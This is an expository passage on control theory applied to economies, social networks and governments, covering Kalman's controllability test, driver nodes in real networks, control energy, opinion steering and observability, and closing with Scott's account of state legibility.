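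The results depend even more on whether players dislike moving their instruments. A player that does has in effect one more target, so it never has enough instruments. Suppose the bank minimises gap² + ¼ × rate², and the government minimises (gap − 1)² + spending². The game now has an equilibrium, with spending and the interest rate both at two thirds and the gap at one third. Each player influences the outcome and neither gets its way, which looks much more like ordinary politics than an endless chase does. Acocella and colleagues advise modellers to add such penalties only where a player really is reluctant to move its instrument, as governments that borrow and banks that fear unsettling markets plainly are.

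Players with some common targets can also act as a single player without any formal agreement, if together they have enough instruments. But extra instruments help less when different players control them. A single planner with more instruments than targets can fix the surplus ones and use the rest, whereas separate players who each use every instrument they have can end up with no equilibrium. Trade balances are the standard example. The balances of n countries sum to zero, so only n − 1 of them can be set independently. One country has to give up using its instrument, or an international body or dominant country has to coordinate the rest.

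### What a yes can hide

Kalman's test assumes inputs of any size and in either direction. If the example bank can move its rate by at most two points either way, removing one point of excess inflation and ending with a zero gap takes five quarters instead of two. Kalman explained that a controllable system with bounded inputs can still return to its target from anywhere, as long as none of its deviations grow by themselves. If some do grow, it can return only from a limited region. For example, if a debt grows by a tenth each quarter and the government can repay at most one unit a quarter, a debt of 9 units falls to 8.9 and eventually to zero, a debt of 10 stays at 10, and a debt of 11 rises to 11.1 and keeps growing. The rank condition gives the same answer in all these cases.

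A bank may also be able to move inflation in only one direction, even when the rank is 2. If the neutral rate is so low that the bank can raise its rate but not cut it, the gap and inflation are both zero or less in every state it can reach from the target, so it can lower inflation but not raise it.

Another weakness is that the result can depend on differences too small to measure. Suppose two regions share a central bank, and in each the output gap fades by 20 per cent a quarter and responds equally to the interest rate. B and AB then lie on the same line, so the bank can't change the difference between the two gaps, which fades at its own pace. Kalman showed that two identical processes driven by one input are not controllable as a pair, however strongly the input acts on each. If the gap in one region instead fades by 21 per cent a quarter, the determinant becomes −0.0025 and the system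 passes the test. But raising the gap in the slower-fading region by one point within two quarters, with the other back at zero, would take a rate cut of 200 points and then a rise of 158.

Statisticians cannot distinguish 20 per cent from 21 in a real region, so a pass of this kind gives almost no information. The problem is worse in large systems, as Liu and Barabási explain. The later columns of the controllability matrix contain high powers of the entries of A, which makes the calculated rank very sensitive to rounding and data errors.

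The last difficulty is nonlinearity. The test uses slopes that are accurate only near the operating point, so it can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. A linear model of a parked car, for example, is uncontrollable because no small turn of the wheel or touch of the accelerator moves the car sideways. Drivers still park between other cars by combining forward, backward and turning movements, whose joint effect the linear model leaves out. For an economy or a government, a failed test near today's conditions therefore rules out only small, direct adjustments, and a pass gives little assurance about a large reform.

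## Find the points of influence in a network

Kalman's test needs the numbers in A and B, but an analyst of a network of companies, officials or friends often knows only who influences whom, not how strongly. In 2011, a version of the test that uses only the links led to claims about how few people someone must reach to steer a network. One objection to these claims was that reaching one person is enough for almost any network.

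### Controllability from the links alone

A system can be drawn as a network in which each state quantity is a *node*, and an arrow, or *link*, runs from each node to every node it influences. The links correspond to the non-zero entries in A. In 1974 the control theorist C.-T. Lin called such a system *structurally controllable* if some choice of values for those entries passes Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost all do, and the exceptions need an exact coincidence among the values. For example, if a minister influences two officials who also influence each other, an input to the minister alone can steer all three, unless, for instance, the minister influences both officials equally and they influence each other equally, so that they always move together.

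Lin proved that a network can fail to be structurally controllable in only two ways. Either no path leads from an input to some node, or the network contains a *dilation*, a group of nodes directly influenced only by a smaller group. Two officials who take instructions only from the same minister, and don't influence each other, form a dilation.

Lin's theorem checks a given set of inputs but doesn't find the smallest set that works. Trying every combination in a network of 50 nodes would take more than a thousand trillion tests. In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks*, replaced the search with a counting problem. A *matching* is a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. A node counts as matched if one of the chosen links points at it. The *minimum input theorem* gives the smallest number of separate input signals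 as

drivers = N − (number of links in the largest matching), or 1 if that is zero

where N is the number of nodes. The unmatched nodes are the *driver nodes*, each of which needs a signal of its own. The reason is that a node can pass on independent control to only one other node, however many it influences. Computers can find the largest matching quickly, even in networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes.

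### A chain and a hub

In a chain of four people, each person influences the next. No two of the three links share a start or an end, so all three belong to the matching. Four people minus three matched links leaves one driver, the first person. If every link has strength 1, the columns of Kalman's matrix are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so the rank is 4. The steerer can therefore set all four states by timing the signal, which moves down the chain one step at a time.

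Now suppose one person, the hub, influences three followers who influence nobody. All three links start at the hub, so a matching can use only one of them, which leaves 4 − 1 = 3 drivers. If the strengths are 1, 2 and 3 and the steerer signals only to the hub, the columns are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2, 3) and then zeros, so the rank is 2. The steerer can choose the hub's state and how far the followers move together, but if everyone starts at zero, the followers' states will always be in the ratio 1:2:3. Sending separate signals to the hub and any two followers removes this restriction.

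The rank that a single node achieves alone measures its influence. This rank is 4 for the first person in the chain and 2 for the hub. Liu and Barabási explain that in a hierarchy without loops it equals the number of levels from the node down to the bottom. If officials pass the same influence to all their subordinates, the head of a ministry with 10,000 staff on seven levels could therefore set only seven quantities independently.

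### Thirty-seven real networks

Liu and colleagues applied the theorem to 37 networks, from food webs and power grids to the World Wide Web. Gene networks needed a larger share of drivers than social networks. The researchers had reasoned that the reverse might be true, because gene networks exist to control cells. The table gives the share of nodes that must be drivers in some of the networks, and the number of drivers each share implies.

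| Network | Nodes | Share of drivers | Drivers (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation, larger map | 4,441 | 96.5% | about 4,290 |
| Ownership of US companies | 7,253 | 82.0% | about 5,950 |
| *E. coli* gene regulation, smaller map | 418 | 75.1% | 314 |
| Email users | 3,188 | 42.6% | about 1,360 |
| Mobile phone users | 36,595 | 20.4% | about 7,500 |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% | 9 |
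| Trust among users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% | about 3,700 |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% | 1 |

The four gene networks needed between 75 and 97 per cent of their nodes as drivers, and the three social communication networks between 20 and 43 per cent. Liu and colleagues concluded that in several social networks "a few individuals could in principle control the whole system", but their figures support this only for small, dense groups. The four workplace networks, of 34 to 77 people, needed only one or two drivers each, but the mobile phone network needed thousands, and two thirds of the members of a trust network built from Wikipedia votes were drivers.

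The drivers also tended not to be hubs. When Liu and colleagues sorted the nodes of model networks into three equal groups by number of links, drivers were much more common in the group with the fewest. A hub with many incoming links almost always has one that the matching can use, so it rarely needs its own signal. Its followers often need one, because the hub can pass independent control to only one of them. Someone whom nobody influences is always a driver, even if they influence nobody. Drivers are therefore not necessarily powerful people, and a network with a large share of them is hard to steer.

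### One input for any network

In the 2011 study, a node's state stays where it is until another node or an input changes it. Inflation behaves this way in the two-variable economy, but the output gap fades by a fifth each quarter. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, objected that most real nodes resemble the output gap. Molecules in a cell break down, and a neuron that receives no signals returns to its resting activity. Cowan and colleagues also pointed out that if no node's state fades on its own, the network can't settle back to rest by itself after a disturbance, whereas many natural systems do.

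A node's own decay is mathematically a link from the node to itself. No two of these self-links share a start or an end, so they match every node, and the minimum input theorem gives one driver for any network. Cowan and colleagues also proved this without matchings, by connecting one signal to every node, setting all links between nodes to zero and giving each node a different decay rate. This system passes Kalman's test, so by Lin's theorem almost every other choice of values passes too.

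A hub with two followers shows how it works. Each quarter the first follower keeps half of its state, the second keeps 80 per cent, and both add whatever the hub sends. The steerer wants the first at 1 and the second at 0. The hub sends −3.33 in one quarter and 2.67 in the next:

first follower: 0.5 × (−3.33) + 2.67 = 1

second follower: 0.8 × (−3.33) + 2.67 = 0

The same two signals leave the followers in different states because the earlier signal fades more slowly in the second follower. If both followers kept half of the earlier signal, their states would always be equal.

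One signal may still have to enter the network at many points. Cowan and colleagues showed that it must enter at a set of nodes from which links lead, directly or indirectly, to every other node. If four people have no links between them, all four must receive the same signal directly.

They concluded that a single input is enough to control a network, but called this "neither reasonable nor practical for real-world networks" and took it as a reason to doubt the method. Almost every system is controllable in this sense, so they thought it more useful to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable and would need excessively large inputs, as when the bank needs a rate cut of 200 points to separate two similar regions.

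### Why both theorems hold

The two results start from different assumptions about A. Structural controllability treats every entry as either fixed at zero or free to take any value. In the 2011 study, the entries for a node's effect on itself are zero unless the data include self-links, whereas in the critics' version they are all free and independent of one another.

Liu and Barabási describe how decay affects the number of drivers. If every node decays at the same rate w, the number is the same as with no decay. The second column of Kalman's matrix changes from AB to AB + wB, which only adds a multiple of the first column, B, and the later columns likewise gain only multiples of earlier ones. Decay therefore reduces the number of drivers only when the rates differ. With two rates, the number is lowest when half the nodes have each rate. So the number of drivers depends on how many nodes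 share a rate, which a map of links doesn't show.

Cowan and colleagues conceded that decay may not matter when the steerer acts much faster than the nodes decay. The theory distinguishes only zero from non-zero, not fast from slow, so whoever applies it has to decide beforehand whether to include decay. Including it cuts the number of signals the mobile phone network needs from about 7,500 to one, and raises the number of quantities the ministry's head can set from seven to 10,000.

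A driver node is a place where an outside steerer applies a signal, so being one gives a person no power over anyone else. Neither the 2011 theorem nor the objection to it supports the popular version of the result, as in the title of Science News' *Networks dominated by rule of the few*, which suggests that a small group could run a society, although the objection reduces the group to one. To calculate the signal, the steerer would need to know the strength of every link, which the theorem was designed not to require. The steerer would also have to be able to set a driver's state at will, but people can refuse.

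Both versions keep the condition that some path must lead from an input to every node. A ministry that runs a campaign through employers can check from the links alone whether the campaign can reach people without jobs, either directly or through someone they know.

The answer also depends on whether people can treat their contacts differently. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (Nepusz and Vicsek, 2011) puts the states on the links instead of the nodes, so a hub can send each follower a different message. The drivers are then the nodes with more outgoing than incoming links, plus one from each connected part in which every node has equal numbers of both. The hub with three followers now needs one driver, the hub itself. Drivers in this model tend to be hubs with many outgoing links, and networks with very unequal numbers of links are easier to control. Both findings are the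 reverse of those for the model with states on the nodes. The link model fits a minister who writes separately to each department, while the node model fits a broadcaster.

### How far the number of links fixes the answer

Liu and colleagues reshuffled the links of each real network while keeping the number of incoming and outgoing links at every node. The number of drivers usually changed little, so they concluded that it depends mainly on how many links each node has. Some networks were exceptions. In the Slashdot network, reshuffling raised the share of drivers from 4.5 to 27.8 per cent. In a large random network, the share of drivers is about e⁻ᵏ, where k is the average number of incoming links per node. This gives 1.8 per cent for four links and 0.03 per cent for eight.

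They also found that networks with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes need the most drivers. According to *Network Controllability Is Determined by the Density of Low In-Degree and Out-Degree Nodes* (Menichetti, Dall'Asta and Bianconi, 2014), the poorly connected nodes matter more than the hubs. In random networks where every node has at least three links in and three out, the share of drivers is practically zero, however unevenly the remaining links are distributed. In one model network of 10,000 nodes, adding 12 per cent more links at the least connected nodes halved the number of drivers.

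How links are arranged has a smaller effect. Pósfai, Liu and colleagues (2013) found in *Effect of correlations on network controllability* that whether a network divides into close-knit groups makes no discernible difference, but whether well-connected nodes link to each other can matter.

Ghasemi, Pósfai and D'Souza (2019), in *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence*, measured how much the number of drivers a network needs can vary when every node keeps its number of links. They rewired networks to need as many or as few drivers as possible. The minimum is at least the number of nodes with no incoming links or the number with no outgoing links, whichever is larger. The hub's three followers have no outgoing links, so any rewiring would need at least three drivers. The range was very narrow for gene networks and some trust networks, and wide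 for airline and Bitcoin trust networks. All these counts leave out differences in how fast nodes fade, so Cowan and colleagues' objection applies to them too.

### Companies, growers and banks

The ownership network of US companies has 6,726 links for its 7,253 nodes, fewer than one per node, so it needs many drivers. The calculation assumes that an owner influences all its companies in fixed proportions. But an owner with a majority of the votes can usually appoint a different board at each company, and the model of Nepusz and Vicsek would describe this better. The 2011 study didn't test which model fits or establish what a company's "state" would be.

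Ghasemi and colleagues included two networks of influence among wine growers, in Napa and on California's Central Coast. A few growers had far more influence than the rest, and most of the drivers were growers with no incoming or no outgoing links. Influence was not concentrated in this way among Bitcoin users who vouched for one another, and more of the need for drivers came from how the links were arranged. These comparisons describe who listens to whom but do not show that anyone could steer what the growers plant or the users buy.

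The evidence for banks is thinner. Menichetti and colleagues mention financial markets as an application, but their calculations use model networks. A linear model is also a poor fit for a bank near insolvency, where a small further loss can stop all its payments. None of these studies sent a signal into a real network of people or firms to see whether the network responded as calculated.

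## Measure the effort that steering takes

The two-quarter plan for removing a point of excess inflation sets the rate at +10 and then −8. Its control energy, the sum of squared inputs, is 10² + 8² = 164. Most goals have many possible plans, so the useful figure is the lowest energy among them.

### The least energy that reaches a goal

The calculation uses a table called the *controllability Gramian*, W, which adds up how strongly each input still affects the state at the deadline. In the example economy with two quarters available, these effects are the two columns of Kalman's matrix, (−0.5, 0) for the last quarter and (−0.4, −0.1) for the one before it. The entries of W are then

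gap with gap: 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41

inflation with inflation: 0² + 0.1² = 0.01

gap with inflation: (−0.5) × 0 + (−0.4) × (−0.1) = 0.04

In the plan that uses the least energy, each quarter's rate is *a* times that quarter's effect on the gap plus *b* times its effect on inflation, with the same *a* and *b* throughout. Any other plan that reaches the goal equals this one plus a set of rate changes whose effects on the gap and on inflation cancel out by the deadline. Because these effects cancel, the other plan's energy is that of the first plan plus that of the changes, so no plan can use less energy than the first.

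Choosing *a* and *b* to hit the goal x gives W⁻¹x, and the least energy is

x′W⁻¹x

where x′ is x written as a row. To lower inflation by one point and end with no gap, *a* is 16 and *b* is −164. The first rate is then 16 × (−0.4) + (−164) × (−0.1) = 10, the second is 16 × (−0.5) = −8, and the energy is 164 as before. The formula needs W to have an inverse, which it does exactly when the system passes Kalman's test within the time allowed.

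### What more time buys

The same calculation with later deadlines gives much cheaper plans.

| Quarters allowed | Interest rates | Energy | Deepest output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +10, −8 | 164 | −5.0 |
| 4 | +3.0, +1.6, −0.2, −2.4 | 17.4 | −2.0 |
| 8 | +0.9 at first, falling to −0.7 | 2.5 | −0.9 |

The goal was reachable throughout, and reaching it took a lot of effort only when it was rushed. The drawback of the slower, eight-quarter plan is that inflation is still 0.6 points above target after a year.

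Liu and Barabási report that extra time generally lowers the energy only up to a point. Reaching a one-point boom with inflation on target takes an energy of 4 in two quarters, 2.2 in eight, and never less than 1.44, because the effect of an early rate cut on output has mostly faded by the deadline. Inflation in the example doesn't fade, so a tiny rate rise can lower it if kept up for long enough, and the energy needed falls to about 0.13 over ten years and towards zero over longer periods.

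Control energy measures the steerer's effort, but steering may also place burdens on other people. Inflation changes each quarter by a fifth of the output gap, so lowering it by one point always takes gaps that add up to −5, whether in one severe quarter or seven mild ones. Lowering inflation over eight quarters instead of two cuts the central bank's control energy by a factor of 65 but leaves the total lost output the same.

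Setting targets for fewer quantities also lowers the energy needed. Lindmark and Altafini (2018) prove in *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems* that bringing a single quantity to 1, while leaving the others free, takes energy equal to 1 divided by that quantity's diagonal entry in W. A bank that targets only inflation therefore needs 1/0.01 = 100 over two quarters instead of 164, but it leaves the economy in a four-point slump.

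### Three ways to summarise the Gramian

W covers every possible goal, but people who compare systems usually want one number. Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, describes the set of states reachable with one unit of energy as an ellipsoid, or an ellipse when there are only two quantities.

The *smallest eigenvalue* of W corresponds to the ellipse's narrowest direction, and its reciprocal is the energy needed to reach the hardest goal at distance 1. The *determinant* measures how much is within reach, since its square root is proportional to the ellipse's area. The *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries, measures how strongly the system amplifies inputs overall. Their values in the example economy are as follows.

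| Quarters allowed | Energy for the hardest goal | Area within reach of one unit | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 166 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 1.63 | 1.27 |

The trace is the easiest measure to calculate and the most misleading. The price control that failed Kalman's test has a determinant of zero, yet its trace over two quarters is 0.5, higher than the interest rate's 0.42. The trace also gives only a lower limit on the average energy over all goals at distance 1. For the interest rate over two quarters, that limit is 4.8, but the true average, which comes from the trace of W⁻¹, is 84.

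The smallest eigenvalue of the controllability Gramian W determines the effort needed to reach the hardest state at a given distance, so it is the right measure for a government that must be ready for anything. That state may be one nobody wants, so a government that has already chosen its goal x needs only x′W⁻¹x, the minimum effort to reach that goal.

### Why large networks are expensive

One signal can control almost any network whose nodes fade at different rates, but the energy required can be enormous. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, give the example of a chain in which each node passes on half its state. Setting the last of ten nodes to 1 requires sending the first a signal of 2⁹ = 512. The energy is the square of the signal, about 262,000. With twenty nodes, it is about 275 billion.

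They also proved a general limit for *symmetric* networks, where each link is equally strong in both directions, provided that all states fade when left alone. With n nodes, of which the steerer controls m, the energy for the hardest goal at distance 1 is at least

(1 − λ²) / λ^(2(n/m − 1))

with n/m rounded up, where λ is the share of itself that the slowest-fading pattern keeps at each step. If λ is 0.9 and the steerer controls one node in 100, the energy is at least 218 million. With five controlled nodes the limit is about 10, and with ten it is 1.3. Ten controlled nodes in a network of 1,000 bring it back to 218 million. The limit holds for every choice of nodes and every deadline, so patience doesn't remove it. To keep the effort bounded as a network grows, the steerer has to control a fixed share of it.

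Controlling a fixed share of a network's nodes can keep the energy needed to steer it from growing as the network grows. Pasqualetti and colleagues divided a ring into clusters and controlled the nodes at each cluster's edges, and the energy stayed constant however many clusters they added. Each cluster needs its own control centre to cancel out the influence of neighbouring clusters. In their simulations of a power grid, an 86-node bibliography network and a spreading infection, the energy dropped abruptly once the number of controlled nodes passed a threshold.

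Sets of drivers chosen to be as small as possible do badly by this measure. In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) calculated the signals for model networks whose drivers came from the matching method. Among random networks of 100 nodes with an average of six or eight links per node, almost none were controllable at ordinary computer precision in the range where the method gave the fewest drivers. With fewer drivers, each has to act through a longer chain, and the energy needed grows roughly exponentially with the chain's length. A few extra inputs at well-chosen places reduce it sharply. The paper is a preprint that, by its own account, three journals rejected. Its published energy figures also allow only one unit of time for steering, which may explain part of the energy needed. The role of chains, though, agrees with what Pasqualetti and colleagues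 proved.

### Networks with a direction

Most real networks aren't symmetric. *The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems* (Nazerian, Asllani and colleagues, 2025) describes most of them as strongly directed and highly *non-normal*, which roughly means that influence flows mainly one way, as from the top of a hierarchy to the bottom. A version of Pasqualetti and colleagues' limit covers such networks, but it includes a correction factor. This factor equals 1 for symmetric networks and can become so large for strongly directed ones that the limit rules out almost nothing.

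Steering a network can take much less energy when influence is stronger in one direction than the other. *Sparsity in control problems*, a 2026 survey, reports that a ring whose links are suitably unequal in this way can be steered from one node with energy that stays bounded however large the ring grows. The survey also describes conditions under which the energy still grows exponentially. One is that the number of steps across the network grows more slowly than the network itself. Social networks probably meet this condition, since a few steps connect most people.

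A network whose links all run one way can still be hard to steer, as the chain that halves every signal shows. If each link doubled the signal instead, a signal of 1/512 would put the tenth node at 1, and no goal at distance 1 would take an effort of more than 1, however long the chain. A steerer at the bottom of the same chain could move only the last node. Lindmark and Altafini therefore look for nodes that give more energy to the network than they receive, and use the strongest net givers as drivers. In contrast, Bof, Baggio and Zampieri (2015), in *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, found that networks whose nodes are all about equally central become practically uncontrollable as they grow, unless the number of controlled nodes grows too.

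A hierarchy that amplifies its leader's signals also amplifies the leader's mistakes. In the doubling chain, an error of 0.01 at the top grows to 5.12 by the tenth node.

### Steering opinions

Opinion models represent each person's opinion as a number, say from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), that moves towards the opinions of the people they listen to. In the simplest version, everyone repeatedly adopts a weighted average of other people's opinions. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that a steerer with unlimited time can shift the shared opinion in such a network from any node with zero energy, for the same reason that slow disinflation takes little effort. Keeping a chosen pattern of disagreement takes more energy, because averaging keeps reducing the differences between people.

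That result assumes that the steerer can push someone's opinion directly. Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram (2024), in *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks*, studied a steerer who can only strengthen or weaken ties, as a platform does when it chooses whose posts people see. People in their model also stop listening to anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. The aim is for everyone to agree on a target, and some targets are then out of reach:

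- A target outside the present range of opinions is impossible. People only move towards one another, so if opinions run from 0.2 to 0.9, no rearrangement of ties produces agreement at 0.
- Agreement on anything is impossible if there is too wide a gap between neighbouring opinions. Camps at −0.6 and 0.6 whose members ignore anyone more than 0.5 away will never meet.
- For every target short of the two extremes, some starting positions defeat the steerer even without those obstacles. Suppose one person is just below the target, everyone else is above it, and that person listens to the others. The others pull this person past the target before the steerer can weaken the ties, and then nobody is left below it.

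Nugent and colleagues assumed a steerer with perfect information and control of every tie, which they acknowledged is unrealistic, so a real platform would face at least these limits. They also found that, without the first two obstacles, a steerer who can create ties can reach any target if nobody is connected at the start, but existing ties can prevent this.

Doliveira, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Input-to-Output Stability and Consensus Control of Opinion Dynamics on Graph State-Space*, propose steering a group's consensus by adding people. They show that newcomers can widen the range of opinions by no more than the distance their own views lie outside it. To reach a target of 0, the group above would therefore need someone whose opinion is 0 or below.

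A majority is often enough in politics. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, tried to push the median opinion past a threshold by adding links between people who never entirely give up their original view. Finding the best links is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Quicker approximate methods worked in some experiments, depending on the network's shape, where the favourable opinions were, and how easily people could be influenced. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which tests whether a target is attainable within a given budget, treats people's susceptibility to influence as something the steerer can't observe directly.

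### What the energy stands for

*Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (2022) describes control energy as the "physical, human, social, or economic resources required for control". In politics these would include money, coercion, attention and political capital. Control energy is calculated by squaring the inputs, which suits some of these resources much better than others.

Squaring the size of each intervention gives a simple formula and expresses the idea that one large intervention does more harm than several small ones, so it favours spreading the effort out. In textbook economics, for example, the waste that a tax causes grows roughly with the square of its rate. But a government that doubles a grant pays twice as much, not four times. If the effort of moving the interest rate were proportional to the size of the move, the bank's least-effort eight-quarter plan would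 change completely. The bank would concentrate its effort, raising the rate by 2.5 points for one quarter, leaving it at neutral for six, and cutting it by half a point in the last.

Attention is closer to a fixed weekly supply, because a cabinet has only so many hours and can't save unused ones for later. Coercion may work best when the government doesn't use it, since a believable threat changes behaviour without a single arrest, and a sum of the inputs used would count that as zero effort. The political capital a move uses depends on its direction as well as its size. Squaring the inputs treats raising a tax by a point and cutting it by a point as equal, but few finance ministers would call them equally hard. A successful policy may even add to its author's political capital.

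There is also no agreed unit for adding these kinds of effort together. The bank can end a one-point boom by next quarter with the 1.6-point rise worked out earlier, at an energy of 2.56. The government can do the same by cutting public spending by 0.8 units, at an energy of 0.64, so it seems to need less effort. If statisticians start recording spending in tenths of a unit, the same cut becomes 8 and its energy 64, and the bank seems to need less effort, although nothing in the economy has changed.

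Studies of opinion have the same difficulty. The overview *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes studies that measure the budget by the number of people the steerer converts. In the 2026 paper on attainable targets, effort is proportional to the influence applied, which represents advertising, outreach and incentives. Biondi and colleagues had to normalise the budgets, and count influencing well-connected people as more effort, before they could compare adding links with influencing people directly.

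Comparisons within a single instrument don't depend on the unit, so the two-quarter disinflation takes 65 times as much effort as the eight-quarter one whether the bank measures its rate in points or hundredths of a point. To compare instruments, someone first has to decide how many points on the interest rate are as hard to bear as a given cut in public spending, and a borrower and a nurse may well disagree.

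## Check what the steerers can see

To return the example economy to its target in two quarters, the bank sets the interest rate at 3.6 times the output gap plus 10 times inflation. It can follow this rule only if it knows both quantities, but the country's statisticians may publish only one. The observability test shows whether the bank can work out the other from the figures it gets. Liu and Barabási point out that a single unknown state quantity may be enough to disable feedback.

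### The mirror image of controllability

Kalman's test for controllability puts B and AB side by side. The test for observability stacks C, the table of what the steerer can measure, on top of CA, which shows how the present state will affect next quarter's readings. With n state quantities, the stack continues to CAⁿ⁻¹, and the system is observable if the stack has rank n.

Suppose the bank can see inflation but not the output gap. C is then (0, 1) and CA is (0.2, 1). Their determinant is 0 × 1 − 1 × 0.2 = −0.2, which is not zero, so the bank can work out both quantities. The second equation of the example gives the method:

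output gap last quarter = 5 × (inflation now − inflation last quarter)

If inflation has risen from 1.0 to 1.3, last quarter's gap was 1.5. If the bank's rate was one point above neutral, the first equation gives a current gap of 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.

The factor of five also multiplies measurement errors. If the first reading is 0.1 too low and the second is 0.1 too high, the change is 0.2 too large and the estimated gap is 1.0 too large. Under the milder rule for holding the target, 1.4 × output gap + 2 × inflation, these two errors would make the bank set its rate 1.3 points too high. Waiting reduces the distortion, because if the rate stays neutral for a year, inflation changes by 0.59 times the original gap and the same two errors distort the estimate by only 0.34. But that estimate is of the gap a year earlier, and any shock during the year will have distorted it.

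Now suppose the bank can see output but not inflation. C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.8, 0), so the determinant is zero. Inflation does not affect output in these equations, so two countries with the same gap and the same interest rates would always have the same output figures, even if one had inflation on target and the other had it ten points above. The bank could not work out inflation from output, however many years of data it had.

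Engineers usually estimate a state with an *observer*, a copy of the model that runs alongside the real system. Each quarter the bank compares the model's figure for inflation with the published one and corrects its estimates by part of the difference. Suppose it adds 0.3 of the difference to the estimated gap and 0.7 to estimated inflation. An error of 0.1 in the published figure shifts the estimated gap by 0.03 at first. But an estimate of the gap that starts 1.5 points wrong is still 0.4 points wrong a year later. With larger corrections, the estimates approach the true state faster but pick up more of the errors in the published figures.

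### Where to put the sensors

A linear network is observable from a set of sensors if and only if the same network, with every arrow reversed, is controllable from inputs at the same places. An input therefore belongs at the start of a chain of influence and a sensor at its end, so in the chain of four people the steerer signals to the first person and listens to the last.

Liu and Barabási describe a procedure that also works for nonlinear systems and needs no numbers. The analyst draws an arrow from each quantity to every other quantity in its equation, then groups the quantities that can reach one another along the arrows. Each group with no arrows coming in from outside needs at least one sensor. In the example, the equation for inflation contains the output gap, but the equation for the gap does not contain inflation. No arrow points to inflation, so someone has to measure it. So a quantity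 that influences nothing else always needs its own sensor. If the health of prisoners affects no other figure that a ministry collects, the ministry can learn about it only by examining prisoners.

These sensors are necessary but not always enough, because different states can produce identical readings. A tax office that sees only total revenue cannot tell whether a small trade is paying in full or a trade twice as large is paying half. It has to measure either the trade's size or the share of tax it pays separately, for example by counting shops.

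An analyst can test for unknown parameters in the same way, by treating them as state quantities that never change. A bank that always keeps its rate at neutral can't learn how strong the rate's effect is, because the unknown coefficient, 0.5, is then always multiplied by zero.

### How states made society measurable

The test assumes the readings already exist, but a state has to create most of its own. It needs lists of people and maps of land, and people need names that stay the same from one list to the next. The political scientist James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is the best-known account of how states did this, and it made "legibility" the usual word for the result. Scott argued that an illegible society hinders any effective intervention by the state, whether the purpose is plunder or public welfare.

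His opening case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to know how much wood, and so how much revenue, a forest would yield each year. Foresters gave each assistant a fixed number of nails, with a different colour for each size class of tree. The assistants walked through a sample plot and put a nail of the matching colour in every tree. Subtracting the leftover nails from the starting number gave the number of trees in each class. The foresters used these counts to draw up tables of expected timber. The tables left out the fodder, fruit, bark, resin, mushrooms and grazing on which villagers depended.

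The foresters then remade the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age. The first crop was a great success, but the second grew poorly, and Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent. The first crop had grown in soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and planting a single species made the forest more vulnerable to pests and storms. In the terms of the test, soil fertility was a state quantity that the foresters measured only through timber. The loss of fertility did eventually reduce the timber, but a crop took about eighty years to grow, so the foresters found out much too late to act.

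Surnames helped officials tell people apart. In a village where everyone knows everyone, "John, William's son" is enough to identify a man, but a tax collector from outside may find six of them. In 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, ordered families without a permanent surname to take one from an alphabetical catalogue. Officials gave different pages to different towns, so in some towns all the surnames began with the same letter. The state gained a list it could check from year to year, but its older records became harder to match to people, because a baptism or debt recorded before the decree was under a name the family no longer used.

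Land registers simplified rights in land. In many villages one household planted a field, others grazed animals on the stubble, and the village redistributed the strips every few years. A register could record only one owner and one tax bill for each parcel. Under the Permanent Settlement of 1793 in Bengal, the British recognised the people who paid the land tax as full owners with a new right to sell, and the cultivators' customary claims lost their force. France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which was a good guide to size until people built houses with fewer openings. Scott blames this tax for harming rural people's health for more than a century. The test for reflexivity covers such reactions to being measured.

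Scott didn't think simplification alone causes disasters. In his account, the worst ones also required planners with great confidence in scientific design, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist.

### Records that help the people recorded

People often want the state to know them, which is the obvious objection to Scott. *Going the Last Mile* (2025), a study of legibility and public pensions in Latin America, quotes Scott and his co-authors, who themselves wrote in 2004 that a state with large plans for its people's welfare must be able to locate citizens "uniquely and unambiguously". A woman without a birth certificate may be unable to prove that she is old enough for a pension. England's parishes recorded baptisms from 1538, and under the poor laws people who could show they belonged to a parish could claim relief from it.

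Scott granted that records serve both good and bad ends. One of his examples is a 1941 map of Amsterdam on which each dot stood for ten Jews. He observed that the same knowledge could have been used to feed them as easily as to deport them. Legibility therefore helps a state do whatever it intends. We can't judge from his book how often states intend well, because he chose his cases to explain failures. A fair count would also have to include vaccination campaigns and clean water, which depend on simplified records too.

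Markets simplify too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, retells the history of grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago. Broad grades let buyers trade wheat they had never seen. They also let the owners of grain elevators, who stored and sold the crop, mix in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system was rigged against them.

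### Measures of legibility

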